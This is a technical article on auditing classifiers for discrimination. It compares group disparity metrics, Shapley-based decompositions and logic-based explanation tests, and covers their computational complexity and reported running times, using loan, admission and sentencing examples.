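Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, express the two ideas as separate equations. One requires the same decision for people who differ only in the protected attribute, and the other requires the same overall distribution of decisions in each group. A little algebra connects them. Write d(x, m) for the decision about a man with unprotected facts x, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and p(x | m) for the proportion of men with those facts. Then

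a(m) − a(w) = Σₓ [d(x, m) − d(x, w)] p(x | w) + Σₓ d(x, m) [p(x | m) − p(x | w)]

The first sum is how much women's approval rate would rise if the bank treated them as it treats men with the same unprotected facts. The second is the part of the gap that comes from men and women having different unprotected facts. Under the rule for employed men, the second sum is zero because equal numbers of men and women are employed, so the whole gap of 0.8 is in the first. Under the rule about unbroken employment, the first sum is zero and the second is 0.4. Under the homeowner rule, homeowners contribute 0.5 to the first sum and everyone else contributes −0.5, so it comes to zero.

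A group metric gives only the total of the two sums. The explanation test shows whether d(x, m) and d(x, w) differ for any x, including one that describes no actual applicant.

An auditor can make a group disparity metric more like the explanation test by comparing men and women who are alike in other ways. Grabowicz and colleagues cite graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate overall but had applied to departments that admitted fewer people. Comparing applicants within each department accounts for this. If the auditor compares only people with identical unprotected features, each approval rate is either 0% or 100%, and any difference between men and women is a dependent decision. But with many features, few applicants have an exact match of the other gender. The explanation test avoids this problem because the auditor can run the classifier on a hypothetical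 match.

### Dividing a gap among features

The algebra separates the effect of gender from that of everything else, but it does not show which of the other features matter. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) divides a gap among individual features using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result among the players who produced it. A feature's share is the average change in the result when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

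As a simplified example, suppose that the bank in the second row of the table starts to require a deposit as well as unbroken employment. Half of the men and half of the women have a deposit, regardless of their employment record. The bank now approves 40 men and 20 women, a gap of 0.2. Adding the employment requirement first widens the gap from 0 to 0.4, and adding it second widens the gap from 0 to 0.2, so its share is the average, 0.3. Adding the deposit requirement first leaves the gap at 0, and adding it second narrows the gap from 0.4 to 0.2, so its share is −0.1. The two shares add up to the gap of 0.2.

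The deposit requirement narrows the gap only by refusing 40 men and 20 women who would otherwise have got loans. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues make a related point about remedies. If income raises the approval rate of both men and women, but men's by more, giving it less weight will reduce the gap by making both groups worse off. If marital status helps men and harms women, giving it less weight will help women at men's expense. A regulator might prefer the second remedy but could not tell from the size of the gap alone that it was available.

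The method first calculates each group's contribution to an overall result, such as the approval rate, and then divides that contribution among the features. It also tests statistically whether a feature contributes differently to the two groups' results. On a standard set of US census data, the Shapley value and four related formulas all detected a gap between men and women. Under most of them, age and weekly working hours counted against women, while marital status counted against men.

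These results show how much each feature contributes to a gap between groups, whereas the explanation test checks whether decisions depend on gender. A feature can account for a large part of a gap even if no decision depends on gender, as unbroken employment does. The shares also have to add up to the gap, so they would total zero for the homeowner rule, although gender affects every decision. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley value can give too much importance to irrelevant features, so they take a majority vote among the five formulas. This should help if the formulas make different mistakes, but they belong to the same mathematical family and may share some.

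### How many decisions depend on gender

Darwiche and Hirth call a classifier biased if at least one of its decisions is biased. This definition is useful for proofs, but very different classifiers can meet it. Suppose that one bank refuses all women, and a second lends to everyone who is employed, except women under 20 who own three houses. Both banks' classifiers are biased under this definition, even if no woman under 20 with three houses ever applies to the second bank.

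Learned classifiers are likely to contain oddities of this kind. A classifier with 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion possible instances, and its training data will cover only a tiny fraction of them. It still classifies the rest, and a single pair of instances that differ only in gender but receive different decisions is enough to make it biased.

A more informative summary is the share of dependent decisions among real applicants:

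share = (number of applicants whose decision is dependent) / (number of applicants)

Among the 200 applicants, the share of decisions that depend on gender is 80% at the bank that lends only to employed men. At the second bank it is 0% if none of the applicants is under 20 and owns three houses. Ignatiev and colleagues describe their all-or-nothing criterion as a "hard version" of an earlier measure of causal discrimination, which is also a proportion. The proportion depends on which inputs it covers. The first bank's rule has only four possible instances, and its decisions on two of them depend on gender, so the share is 50% if each instance counts equally. It is 80% among the applicants because most of them are employed.

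Computing the share of dependent decisions requires a sample of applicants, which the explanation test does not. But the auditor doesn't need to know anyone's gender, because running the classifier on an applicant's unprotected facts with every combination of protected values shows whether the decision is dependent. An approval rate for women, in contrast, requires knowing which applicants are women. The share also doesn't require outcomes, so the auditor can compute it even though the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

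The share does not show who benefits. Under the homeowner rule it is 100%, but 50 men and 50 women get loans they would not have got as the other gender, and equally many lose out. It would be better to report those numbers separately for each group. The share also leaves out the 20 unemployed women whose refusals have gender in only some of their explanations.

A share of zero in a sample does not prove that the classifier ignores gender. If 1.5% of all decisions depended on gender, a random sample of 200 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. At a bank with a million applicants, 1.5% is 15,000 people. An auditor who wants a guarantee still needs the verdict on the whole classifier, while the share roughly indicates how much a positive verdict matters in practice.

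### Using gender to correct a score

Sometimes a classifier uses gender to remove an inaccuracy that harms women. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found that women in Broward County, Florida, reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score. Fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, and this two-point difference held across the range of scores.

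The Post Conviction Risk Assessment, like COMPAS, leaves out gender. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* describes a study of 14,310 federal offenders in which the tool predicted arrests well for both men and women but overestimated the risk for women.

Suppose a court detains every defendant with a score of seven or more. This rule satisfies unawareness, and no explanation of its decisions includes gender. But the court detains women with a score of seven and releases men with a score of six, although those men are more likely to reoffend. If the court subtracts two points from women's scores, it will detain women only if their original score is nine or more. The scores are then much better calibrated, since a woman with a corrected score of five is about as likely to reoffend as a man with a score of five.

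The explanation test is now positive. A man with a score of seven is detained for the single reason {score of seven, man}, and a woman with the same score is released for the single reason {score of seven, woman}. The correction improves calibration, but it also makes the decisions about everyone with an original score of seven or eight depend on gender. It may also widen the difference in detention rates if the court already detained a smaller proportion of women than of men.

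Corbett-Davies and Goel use this example to argue against anti-classification, their name for the requirement that decisions must not depend on protected attributes. Their formula for it is the same as the one for unawareness, so their argument applies directly to the property the explanation test checks. They think leaving out gender when it improves predictions will generally produce unjustifiable disparities. Wisconsin uses gender-specific tools for this reason, and its Supreme Court accepted the practice in 2016, reasoning that it promotes accuracy.

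The man with a score of seven can object that the court would have released him if he had been a woman. That is true, and he can't change the fact that women have a lower average risk. Another objection is that poor calibration isn't necessarily unfair. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that a judge can use scores that are calibrated differently for men and women without wronging either group, as long as the practice has the same average expected benefit for both. That condition may be hard to meet if the court detains women at a lower risk than men.

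The positive finding is correct because gender does change some decisions, but it does not show whether the change is justified. An auditor who accepts the correction can still use the test by treating the corrected score as an unprotected feature and checking whether gender affects the decision in any other way. The auditor can then use outcome data to check whether two points is the right correction, since the test would give the same result if the court subtracted four.

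### What the defenders of each method argue

Cooper and Bousdira criticise statistical metrics for depending on the data and ignoring most of what is known about each person, which can hide unfairness. They distinguish distributive fairness, which concerns outcomes, from procedural fairness, which concerns how the decision was made, and place their own work mainly in the second category. The homeowner rule illustrates the distinction because it produces equal outcomes through an absurd procedure. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2024), in *Identifying Reasons for Bias*, add that most methods for building fair systems need training data that include personal characteristics, and do not show which individuals the system treats unfairly.

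Equalising a metric across groups can also create new unfairness. Grabowicz and colleagues found that some methods for training fair classifiers introduce reverse discrimination. They also cite research suggesting that constraining disparities can harm women with short hair or programming skills, because those features are associated with men. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that if the distribution of risk differs between groups, accurate predictions will usually give different error rates, and equalising those rates may require treating some low-risk people as high-risk.

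The strongest argument for group metrics is that a rule can exclude a group without mentioning it. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite literacy tests, which some US states used until the 1960s to keep black citizens from voting. A rule that admits only people who pass the test has no explanation that contains race, whatever its authors intended, but comparing pass rates could reveal its effect. Group metrics also work without access to the classifier, so an outsider can apply them to a secret program or a human loan officer. The law firm Ogletree points out that outcome data can also serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring disparities even if the guidelines disappear, because they could still be liable for them.

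Biased records are a problem for both methods. As *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) explains, a model that predicted every recorded outcome perfectly would have equal error rates and be calibrated, even if unfair influences had shaped those outcomes. For example, the police may arrest black people more often than white people for the same minor offence. A model that predicts arrests perfectly would reproduce the difference. If race is not one of its inputs, the explanation test will not detect the problem either.

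*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the 2018 paper, rejects both approaches as principles for designing algorithms. It shows that requiring equal outcomes or errors, or requiring that protected attributes have no effect, typically leads to policies that are worse by every standard under consideration. In its example of college admissions, several popular definitions of fairness would produce a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than one the college could have chosen without them. The paper recommends that the college decide openly how much it values diversity and preparation, and design its policy accordingly.

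This objection is weaker when the methods are used for an audit, since an auditor can measure a disparity or find a dependent decision without demanding that the college eliminate it. But the 2018 paper also questions the methods' value for detecting discrimination. It describes a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, and race appears in no explanation. The bank still refuses creditworthy black applicants who live in high-risk neighbourhoods. An auditor would have to ask what the bank could have learned from the information it chose to ignore to discover this.

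## Computing the test, and when changing the attribute is enough

The theorem about single decisions lets an auditor do half of the test with very little computation. Every explanation of a decision contains a protected attribute exactly when changing protected attributes alone could change the decision, so the auditor doesn't need to find any explanations. The auditor keeps the applicant's unprotected facts fixed, runs the classifier on every combination of protected values, and checks whether the decision changes. If gender is the only protected attribute and has two recorded values, this takes one extra run. Checking whether at least one explanation contains a protected attribute can take far more work.

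### Changing the attribute

Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, proved that a feature is necessary for a decision exactly when changing that feature alone can change the decision. Huang and colleagues had already reduced testing necessity to a single check of whether the values of all the other features are together sufficient for the decision. Checking sufficiency is generally hard for a neural network because the features outside the set being checked can take so many combinations of values. But here only one feature is outside the set, so the auditor only has to run the network once for each value of that feature. This works for any classifier the auditor can run.

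With several protected attributes, the number of combinations is the product of the number of values each attribute can take. If the protected attributes are gender (two values), ethnicity (six) and age band (five), there are 60 combinations. One is the applicant's own, so the test needs 59 extra runs. Twenty yes-or-no attributes would require more than a million.

A numerical attribute can have too many values to try, but a decision tree only compares it with certain thresholds, so the auditor can try one value from each interval these thresholds create. If a tree compares age only with 18 and 40, two extra runs are enough. For a neural network, the auditor can try every whole-number age, which covers everybody if the application form asks for age in whole years.

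An auditor can also test the effect of changing the attribute without seeing how the classifier works, by submitting the same application with a different gender and comparing the decisions. Proving that a set of facts is sufficient usually requires access to the model itself, because the proof has to cover every possible applicant who shares those facts.

The shortcut gives less information than the explanations. Lisa's college admits people who have good grades and either passed the exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are protected, so an auditor would test Lisa with the three other combinations of the two. The college admits her in every case, so her admission does not depend on those attributes. These runs prove that her good grades and exam result together were enough, but not that she needed both. They also don't show that the college treats Heather and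 Nancy differently because of their hometowns. In the bank example, one extra run shows that the bank would have refused the unemployed woman if she had been a man, but not that it would still refuse her if she found a job. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call their result "bittersweet" because a condition so easy to check may be too strong to explain much.

### Building one explanation

To find an explanation, the auditor can go through the applicant's facts one at a time, as in the proof that every decision has an explanation, and drop each fact if the remaining ones still guarantee the decision. Computer scientists call this a greedy algorithm. One pass is enough, because a fact that was needed in a larger set is still needed after other facts are removed. With n features, the procedure takes n sufficiency checks.

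The result depends on the order, as two runs on Lisa's admission show:

| Protected facts first | Outcome | Exam first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich hometown | Drop | Passed exam | Drop |
| Woman | Drop | Woman | Drop |
| Passed exam | Keep | Rich hometown | Keep |
| Good grades | Keep | Good grades | Keep |
| **Explanation** | {good grades, passed exam} | **Explanation** | {good grades, rich hometown} |

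If the auditor starts with the hometown, they can drop it because good grades and the exam are enough. They then have to keep the exam, since the college rejects Nancy, who has good grades but failed the exam and comes from an ordinary hometown. If the auditor starts with the exam, they can drop it because the rich hometown is still in the set, but they then have to keep the hometown.

The procedure can reach any minimal sufficient explanation if it first tries to remove the facts outside that explanation. It removes all of them, because the facts that remain always include the explanation and are therefore sufficient. It then keeps every fact in the explanation, because the explanation is minimal. A college that had to give Lisa only one explanation could therefore choose which one by choosing the order, unless a regulator prescribed the order.

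Trying to remove the protected facts first finds an explanation free of protected attributes whenever one exists. Suppose E is such an explanation. While the auditor is trying the protected facts, the set still contains every unprotected fact, including all of E. The set therefore stays sufficient as each protected fact is removed, and the auditor can remove them all. If a protected fact remains, no explanation free of protected attributes exists, and the decision is dependent. The procedure gives the same verdict as the shortcut. When the decision is not dependent, it also finds a minimal set of unprotected facts that would have been enough for the decision whatever the person's gender or hometown.

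### Finding an explanation that contains the attribute

Trying to remove the protected facts last does not reliably find an explanation that contains one. Suppose a lender gives loans to men with a job and to anyone with both savings and a guarantor. If a man with a job, savings and a guarantor gets a loan, the decision has two explanations, {man, job} and {savings, guarantor}. If the auditor tries "job" first, they can remove it because savings and a guarantor are enough. They then have to keep those two facts, and can remove "man" at the end. Starting with "savings" would have led to {man, job}. With 20 unprotected facts, there are more than two quintillion orders, so the auditor can't try them all.

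Huang and colleagues search for a suitable set of facts instead of a suitable order. Their method rests on a condition for an attribute t to be relevant, which means that at least one explanation contains it:

t is relevant ⇔ some set X containing t is sufficient, but X without t is not

If there is such a set X, it contains at least one explanation, because it is sufficient. That explanation must include t, since otherwise X without t would contain it and be sufficient too. Conversely, any explanation that includes t is such a set. In the lender's case, {man, job, savings} meets the condition for "man" even though it isn't minimal. Not requiring minimality saves work, because testing a candidate takes only two sufficiency checks, whereas confirming that it is a minimal explanation takes one check for the set and another for each fact in it.

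There are still too many candidates to test one by one, so Huang and colleagues designed a loop that uses each failure to narrow the search. They applied it to monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the decision. For example, a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. To check whether a set of facts is sufficient, the auditor runs the classifier twice, once with all the other features at their lowest values and once with them at their highest. If both runs give the same decision, so does every combination in between, and the facts are sufficient.

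In each round, a SAT solver proposes a candidate. A SAT solver is a program that looks for yes-or-no values satisfying a list of logical conditions. Here the values state which facts are in the set, and t always is. There are three possible outcomes:

- The candidate is not sufficient. No smaller set inside it is sufficient either, so later candidates must include at least one fact from outside it.
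- The candidate is sufficient even without t. The same is true of every larger set that contains it, so later candidates must leave out at least one of its other facts.
- The candidate is sufficient, but not without t. The attribute is relevant, and the greedy algorithm can reduce the candidate to an explanation that contains it.

The lender's rule is monotonic if "man" counts as the higher value of gender. A search for an explanation containing "man" might go like this:

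| Candidate | Sufficient? | Sufficient without "man"? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | No | | Include job, savings or guarantor |
| man, savings, guarantor | Yes | Yes | Leave out savings or guarantor |
| man, savings | No | | Include job or guarantor |
| man, job, savings | Yes | No | "Man" is relevant |

If the solver finds no candidate that satisfies all the conditions, no explanation includes the attribute, but reaching that answer can take many rounds. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a classifier gives a positive decision if at least two of three features are present, and it ignores a fourth. Proving that the fourth is irrelevant can take seven rounds, even though there are only eight candidates.

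The classifier must also be monotonic in the protected attribute. The two-run check would therefore be unreliable for the bank that lends to men who own a home and to women who do not, since being a man sometimes helps and sometimes hurts an applicant. For classifiers that are not monotonic, the auditor can keep the loop and replace the two runs with a different sufficiency check. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) presents the loop in this general form. In *Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification*, Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) tested an algorithm for general classifiers on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Their algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than general-purpose solvers for quantified Boolean formulas, which can directly express statements of the form "there is a set such that for every person".

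### How the difficulty depends on the model

Complexity theory classifies questions by how fast the time needed to answer them grows with the size of the input, which here is the model. A question is in P if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. It is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check that quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. In Σ₂ᵖ, one level higher, a "yes" still has a certificate, but checking it can be as hard as answering a question in NP or coNP. A question is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. No known method is always fast for the complete questions in NP, coNP or Σ₂ᵖ.

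Checking sufficiency is in coNP for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, because we can show that a set of facts is not sufficient by running the classifier on one person who matches it and gets a different decision. The set X in Huang and colleagues' condition is the certificate for relevance. If sufficiency can be checked in polynomial time, so can the certificate, and relevance is in NP. Otherwise, relevance is in Σ₂ᵖ.

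The results for the main families of models are as follows, for one attribute with few values:

| Model | Is a set sufficient? | Is the attribute in every explanation? | Is it in some explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | P | P | P |
| Monotonic classifier | P | P | NP-complete |
| Restricted logical circuit | P | P | NP-complete |
| Random forest | coNP-complete | P | In Σ₂ᵖ |
| Neural network | In coNP | P | In Σ₂ᵖ |

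The circuits in the table consist of "and" and "or" gates, with restrictions that make sufficiency easy to check. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) gives the result on sufficiency for random forests. Deciding relevance is as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ, even for classifiers that are just a list of conditions, such as "refuse if A and B, or if C and D". A neural network can represent such a list with one hidden unit per condition, so deciding relevance is just as hard for neural networks.

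Decision trees are easier because each path gives direct information about the explanations. For every path that leads to a different decision, we list the applicant's facts that keep her off that path. An explanation must include at least one fact from each list, since otherwise someone could match it and still follow the path. We then delete every list that contains all of another list. The remaining lists are the contrastive explanations, and an attribute is relevant exactly when it appears in at least one of them. For example, the bank's tree checks employment and then gender, and only the path for employed men leads to a loan. The unemployed woman's employment status and gender both keep her off that path, so the only list is {unemployed, woman} and both facts are relevant.

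Capdevielle and Cifuentes extended this method to trees with numerical features. They also showed that small changes to the question can make it hard to answer even for trees. It is NP-complete to decide whether some explanation contains all the attributes in a given set, though their algorithm is still reasonably fast for a set of two, such as gender and race.

Checking unawareness for a whole classifier can be easier than checking whether an attribute is in some explanation of one decision. A classifier fails unawareness if two people who differ only in protected attributes get different decisions. Running the classifier on such a pair confirms the failure, so checking unawareness is in coNP even for a neural network. For one decision, the certificate is a set of facts about that person, and confirming that the set is sufficient means ruling out every possible exception. Ignatiev and colleagues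 show that deciding whether all explanations of one decision are fair is in Π₂ᵖ, the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ in which "no" answers have the certificates, and they conjecture that it is complete for that class.

For example, comparing Scott with an otherwise identical applicant from an ordinary hometown proves that their college's classifier is not neutral, whichever of the two files the auditor starts from. To find that the hometown appears in some of Robin's explanations but none of April's, the auditor has to check which of each applicant's own facts are sufficient for the decision.

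Capdevielle and Cifuentes found a similar gap for ordered binary decision diagrams, a kind of circuit that checks features in a fixed order. A computer can quickly determine whether at least one decision of such a classifier depends on a given attribute, but they left open whether it can always quickly determine if the attribute is relevant to a particular decision.

For decision trees with yes-or-no features, an algorithm can count the possible instances whose decisions depend on an attribute, in time proportional to the square of the tree's size. Dividing this count by the total number of possible instances gives the share of decisions that depend on the attribute, with every instance weighted equally. One experiment used these counts to rank the features of trees with 450 to 900 leaves, trained on US census data to predict income. Race was among the features with the lowest counts. But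 the counts include every combination of feature values, so they don't measure how many real people's decisions depended on race.

### Compiling the classifier into a circuit

An auditor with many files to check can do most of the work in advance. Darwiche and Hirth first translate the classifier into a circuit that makes the same decisions. This translation can take a long time and produce a very large circuit, but it only has to be done once. For each applicant, they then turn the circuit into a "reason circuit", which represents all the explanations of the decision without listing them.

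The bank's refusals show how this works. The bank refuses people who are employed and women, and it refuses people who are unemployed whatever else is true of them:

(employed and woman) or (unemployed and true)

The next step, called consensus, adds a condition for the cases where the decision is the same for both values of the feature being checked. Here that feature is employment, and the bank refuses both employed and unemployed women:

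(employed and woman) or (unemployed and true) or (woman and true)

The final step, filtering, replaces every fact that is not true of the applicant with "false". For the unemployed woman, "employed" becomes false, which leaves "unemployed or woman", her two explanations. Without the consensus step, filtering would have left only "unemployed" and lost the explanation that contains gender. Darwiche and Hirth point out that an earlier method by Shih and colleagues could miss explanations in a similar way.

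We can test whether the refusal is dependent by replacing every unprotected fact in the reason circuit with "true". This gives "true or woman", which always holds, so there is an explanation without gender and the refusal is not dependent. For the employed woman, filtering leaves "(employed and woman) or woman". Replacing "employed" with "true" gives "woman", which does not always hold, so her refusal is dependent. Each step takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, even if the decision has billions of explanations. The same calculation handles any number of protected attributes at once, without trying every combination of their values.

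The reason circuit can also show that gender is in some explanation. Setting "woman" to true in "unemployed or woman" gives a formula that always holds, and setting it to false gives "unemployed". The two results differ, so gender appears in an explanation. But comparing two large circuits can be slow, and Huang and colleagues' hardness result for relevance applies to circuits of this type.

### Running times on real data

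These methods can be more practical than worst-case results suggest. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) notes that problems that are intractable in theory are not necessarily intractable in practice, because automated reasoning has improved greatly over the last couple of decades.

Huang and colleagues tested relevance on an ordinary laptop. They used circuits learned from 11 datasets, with 183 to 513 features and about 3,700 to 9,500 nodes, and asked 100 questions about each. Instead of using the loop, they wrote the condition for relevance as a single formula and gave it to a SAT solver. The average time per question ranged from half a second to 23 seconds across the datasets, but the slowest question took almost 16 minutes. The attribute was relevant in 85% to 100% of cases.

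They tested the loop on deep lattice networks, a kind of neural network that can be built to be monotonic, with 200 questions for each of five datasets. The average time per question ranged from 1.4 to 8.3 seconds across the datasets, and the longest search took 40 seconds and 291 calls to the SAT solver. Running the network took at least 97% of the time, so a faster network would help more than a faster solver. The attribute was relevant in 35% to 74% of cases. In both experiments the features were chosen at random, so these percentages don't measure how often gender or race is relevant.

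Ignatiev and colleagues tested unawareness on classifiers trained with XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each model had 50 trees per class, with a depth of three. They used four datasets, on reoffending (COMPAS), income (Adult), credit risk (German) and a promotion exam for firefighters that led to a US Supreme Court case (Ricci). They trained ten models on each dataset and tested each protected feature separately:

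| Dataset | People | Yes-or-no features | Tests | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 46 | 60 | 0.6 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Adult | 14,113 | 65 | 20 | 12 seconds | 64 seconds |
| German | 1,000 | 1,073 | 20 | 87 seconds | 18 minutes |
| Ricci | 118 | 235 | 10 | 0.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The German models took longest although the dataset has only 1,000 people, probably because it has so many features. Of the 110 tests, 108 found dependent decisions. The two exceptions were tests of COMPAS models on the racial category "Other". The tests do not show how many real people these decisions would affect.

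The same paper gives a test for bias in the training data that takes time proportional to the number of records. Here, a dataset is biased if it contains two people with the same unprotected facts but different protected attributes and different outcomes. The test groups records with identical unprotected facts, then looks for a group with more than one outcome and more than one combination of protected values.

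If the data are biased, every model that fits them perfectly must make decisions that depend on a protected feature. The COMPAS and Adult datasets were biased with respect to all their protected features. On COMPAS, a model that satisfies unawareness can correctly classify at most 69.73% of people, partly because some people have identical records but different outcomes.

The German and Ricci data were not biased, yet all 30 tests of models trained on them were positive, so those models used protected attributes without needing them to fit the data. The paper illustrates this with five students who say whether they would enjoy a hike. Two standard programs learn to predict their answers from gender alone, but a tree that checks whether it is sunny and whether the student has classes fits the answers just as well. Ignatiev and colleagues found rules that fit the Ricci data perfectly without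 race, but those rules contained 68 conditions. Four simpler rules, with seven conditions in total, were 97.5% accurate.

However, the data test can miss bias. If a bank's records include account numbers and the auditor treats them as unprotected, no two customers have the same unprotected features, and the test can never find bias. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that any test meeting their other requirements for a measure of bias has this problem with irrelevant features.

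### What limits exact methods

Recent work has made tests for relevance easier to program, but the computation they need still depends on the type of model. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, developed a language in which an auditor can query a classifier much as one would query a database. Necessity and relevance can each be written as a fixed query in this language. If sufficiency is quick to check, as it is for decision trees and some circuits, a computer can answer such a query with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, though each call can take longer as the model grows. Arenas and colleagues consider this acceptable partly because the tree-based models that researchers study in this field are often of moderate size.

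Random forests and neural networks don't meet that condition, so even one step of the greedy algorithm may require a hard proof about every possible input. Approximate methods avoid the proof but give up the guarantee. The attribute-changing shortcut doesn't need such a proof and is exact for a neural network of any size, as long as the auditor can try every protected value.

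## Approximate explanations and language models

Many popular tools explain a decision without proving that any set of facts is sufficient. Some look for explanations that hold for most applicants instead of all, some give each feature a score, and some explain a simpler copy of the model. With all of these tools, the presence or absence of gender in an explanation has a different meaning than in the exact test.

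### Explanations that hold for most applicants

A probabilistic explanation has to hold only for a chosen proportion of people, δ. A set S of the applicant's facts is sufficient at level δ when

Pr(κ(x) = κ(v) | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S) ≥ δ

The left-hand side is the precision of the set, the share of people with those facts who get the same decision as the applicant. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2024) explain in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* that giving up some precision makes explanations shorter. Anchors, a program published in 2018, looks for short rules of this kind by running the model on many artificial variations of the applicant.

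Suppose a bank lends to everyone with a steady income except members of an ethnic minority, who make up 3% of people with steady incomes. A man from the majority has a steady income and gets a loan. The bank would have refused him if he had belonged to the minority, so the decision depends on his ethnicity, and its only exact explanation is {steady income, majority}. But the bank lends to 97% of people with steady incomes, so at a level of 95%, {steady income} is a complete explanation, and it doesn't include his ethnicity.

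This breaks the single-decision theorem that every explanation of a dependent decision contains a protected attribute. A 95% level allows exceptions in 5% of cases, and the entire minority fits within that 5%. Raising the level to 98% would bring ethnicity back into this explanation, but that level would still miss a minority of 1%. The smaller a group is, the stricter the level has to be to protect it. If a bank approves 96% of its applicants, the empty set explains every approval at the 95% level, however the bank chooses the 4% it rejects.

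The discrimination is still visible in the minority's files. A woman from the minority with a steady income is refused, and {minority} explains her refusal with a precision of 100%, while {steady income} has a precision of 3%. But an auditor who picks files at random will pick about 97 from the majority for every three from the minority. In the exact test, the man's file would have been as informative as hers.

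Precision also depends on the population the auditor uses. If the auditor generates artificial applicants and makes half of them members of the minority, the bank lends to only 50% of those with steady incomes, and the man's explanation has to include his ethnicity.

Conversely, an explanation can include a protected attribute that the classifier ignores. For example, 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have an unbroken employment record, so the bank that lends to anyone with such a record lends to 80% of men and 60% of all applicants. At a level of 80%, {man} is therefore a minimal explanation of every loan to a man, although no decision depends on gender. The auditor can prevent this error by generating applicants whose gender is independent of their other features. Adding gender to a set of facts then changes its precision only if the classifier uses gender.

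The method of dropping facts one at a time also becomes unreliable, because adding a fact to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. Suppose the man from the majority lives in a district where half of the people with steady incomes belong to the minority. The precision of {steady income} is 97%, but the precision of {steady income, district} is 50%. An auditor who starts with all the man's facts and tries to drop his ethnicity first has to keep it. After dropping the district, the auditor is left with {steady income, majority}, although {steady income} would have been enough. In the exact test, trying to drop the protected facts first always finds an explanation without them if one exists.

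In practice, the rules may not even reach the required precision. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) ran Anchors on 100 people from the Adult census data to explain a model's predictions of their incomes. When they required 95% precision, the rules averaged 93.0%, and when they required 90%, the rules averaged 89.3%.

For a single decision, the attribute-changing shortcut avoids all these problems, because its result doesn't depend on how many people belong to each group.

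### Scoring the features

The Shapley value can divide a single decision among the features, just as it can divide a gap between groups. SHAP, a widely used program for explaining models, is based on this idea. With an approval counted as 1 and a refusal as 0, φ(S) is the average decision over all instances that share a set S of the applicant's facts. A feature's score is the average change in φ when its value is added to S, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

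The bank that lends only to employed men has two features, so there are only two orders. For an unemployed man, the averages are:

- 1/4 with nothing fixed, since the bank approves one of the four instances;
- 1/2 with "man" fixed;
- 0 with "unemployed" fixed;
- 0 with both fixed.

His scores are therefore

gender: ½ × (1/2 − 1/4) + ½ × (0 − 0) = 1/8

employment: ½ × (0 − 1/4) + ½ × (0 − 1/2) = −3/8

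His only minimal sufficient explanation is {unemployed}, so gender plays no part in it, but gender still gets a score of 1/8. The same calculation for all four applicants gives:

| Applicant | Gender score | Employment score | Explanations that contain gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed man | 3/8 | 3/8 | All |
| Employed woman | −3/8 | 1/8 | All |
| Unemployed woman | −1/8 | −1/8 | Some |
| Unemployed man | 1/8 | −3/8 | None |

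The gender scores of the two unemployed applicants are equal in size, so their size doesn't distinguish her refusal, for which being a woman was enough, from his, which had nothing to do with being a man.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example in which a feature that appears in no explanation has the largest score. Their classifier has four yes-or-no features, and it outputs yes if the first feature is absent and exactly one of the other three is present. If all four are absent, the output is no, and the only explanation is the absence of the last three. The first feature is irrelevant, because the output would still be no if it were present. Yet it scores 0.17, while each of the others scores −0.12.

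They then examined all 65,534 classifiers with four yes-or-no features, leaving out the two that always give the same answer. In 99.67% of them, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero score for at least one instance. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one, and in 1.90% an irrelevant feature had the largest score. These figures may overstate how common the problem is, because they count a classifier if even one of its 16 instances is affected. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in only 1,664 of about a million instances. Most of these classifiers are also arbitrary tables that no bank would use. However, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outscore relevant ones for any number of yes-or-no features.

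In 11.90% of the classifiers, a relevant feature had a score of zero, which is worse for an auditor. Suppose a lender asks three yes-or-no questions and lends to men who give the same answer to all three and to women who do not. A man who answers yes every time gets a loan. Every decision by this lender depends on gender, and the only explanation of his loan contains his gender and all three answers. Adding his gender changes the average decision as follows:

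| Answers already fixed | Change when "man" is added |
|---|---|
| None | −1/4 |
| One | −1/4 |
| Two | 0 |
| Three | 1/2 |

The Shapley value gives the four rows equal weight, so the score for gender is exactly zero. Each of the three answers gets 1/6.

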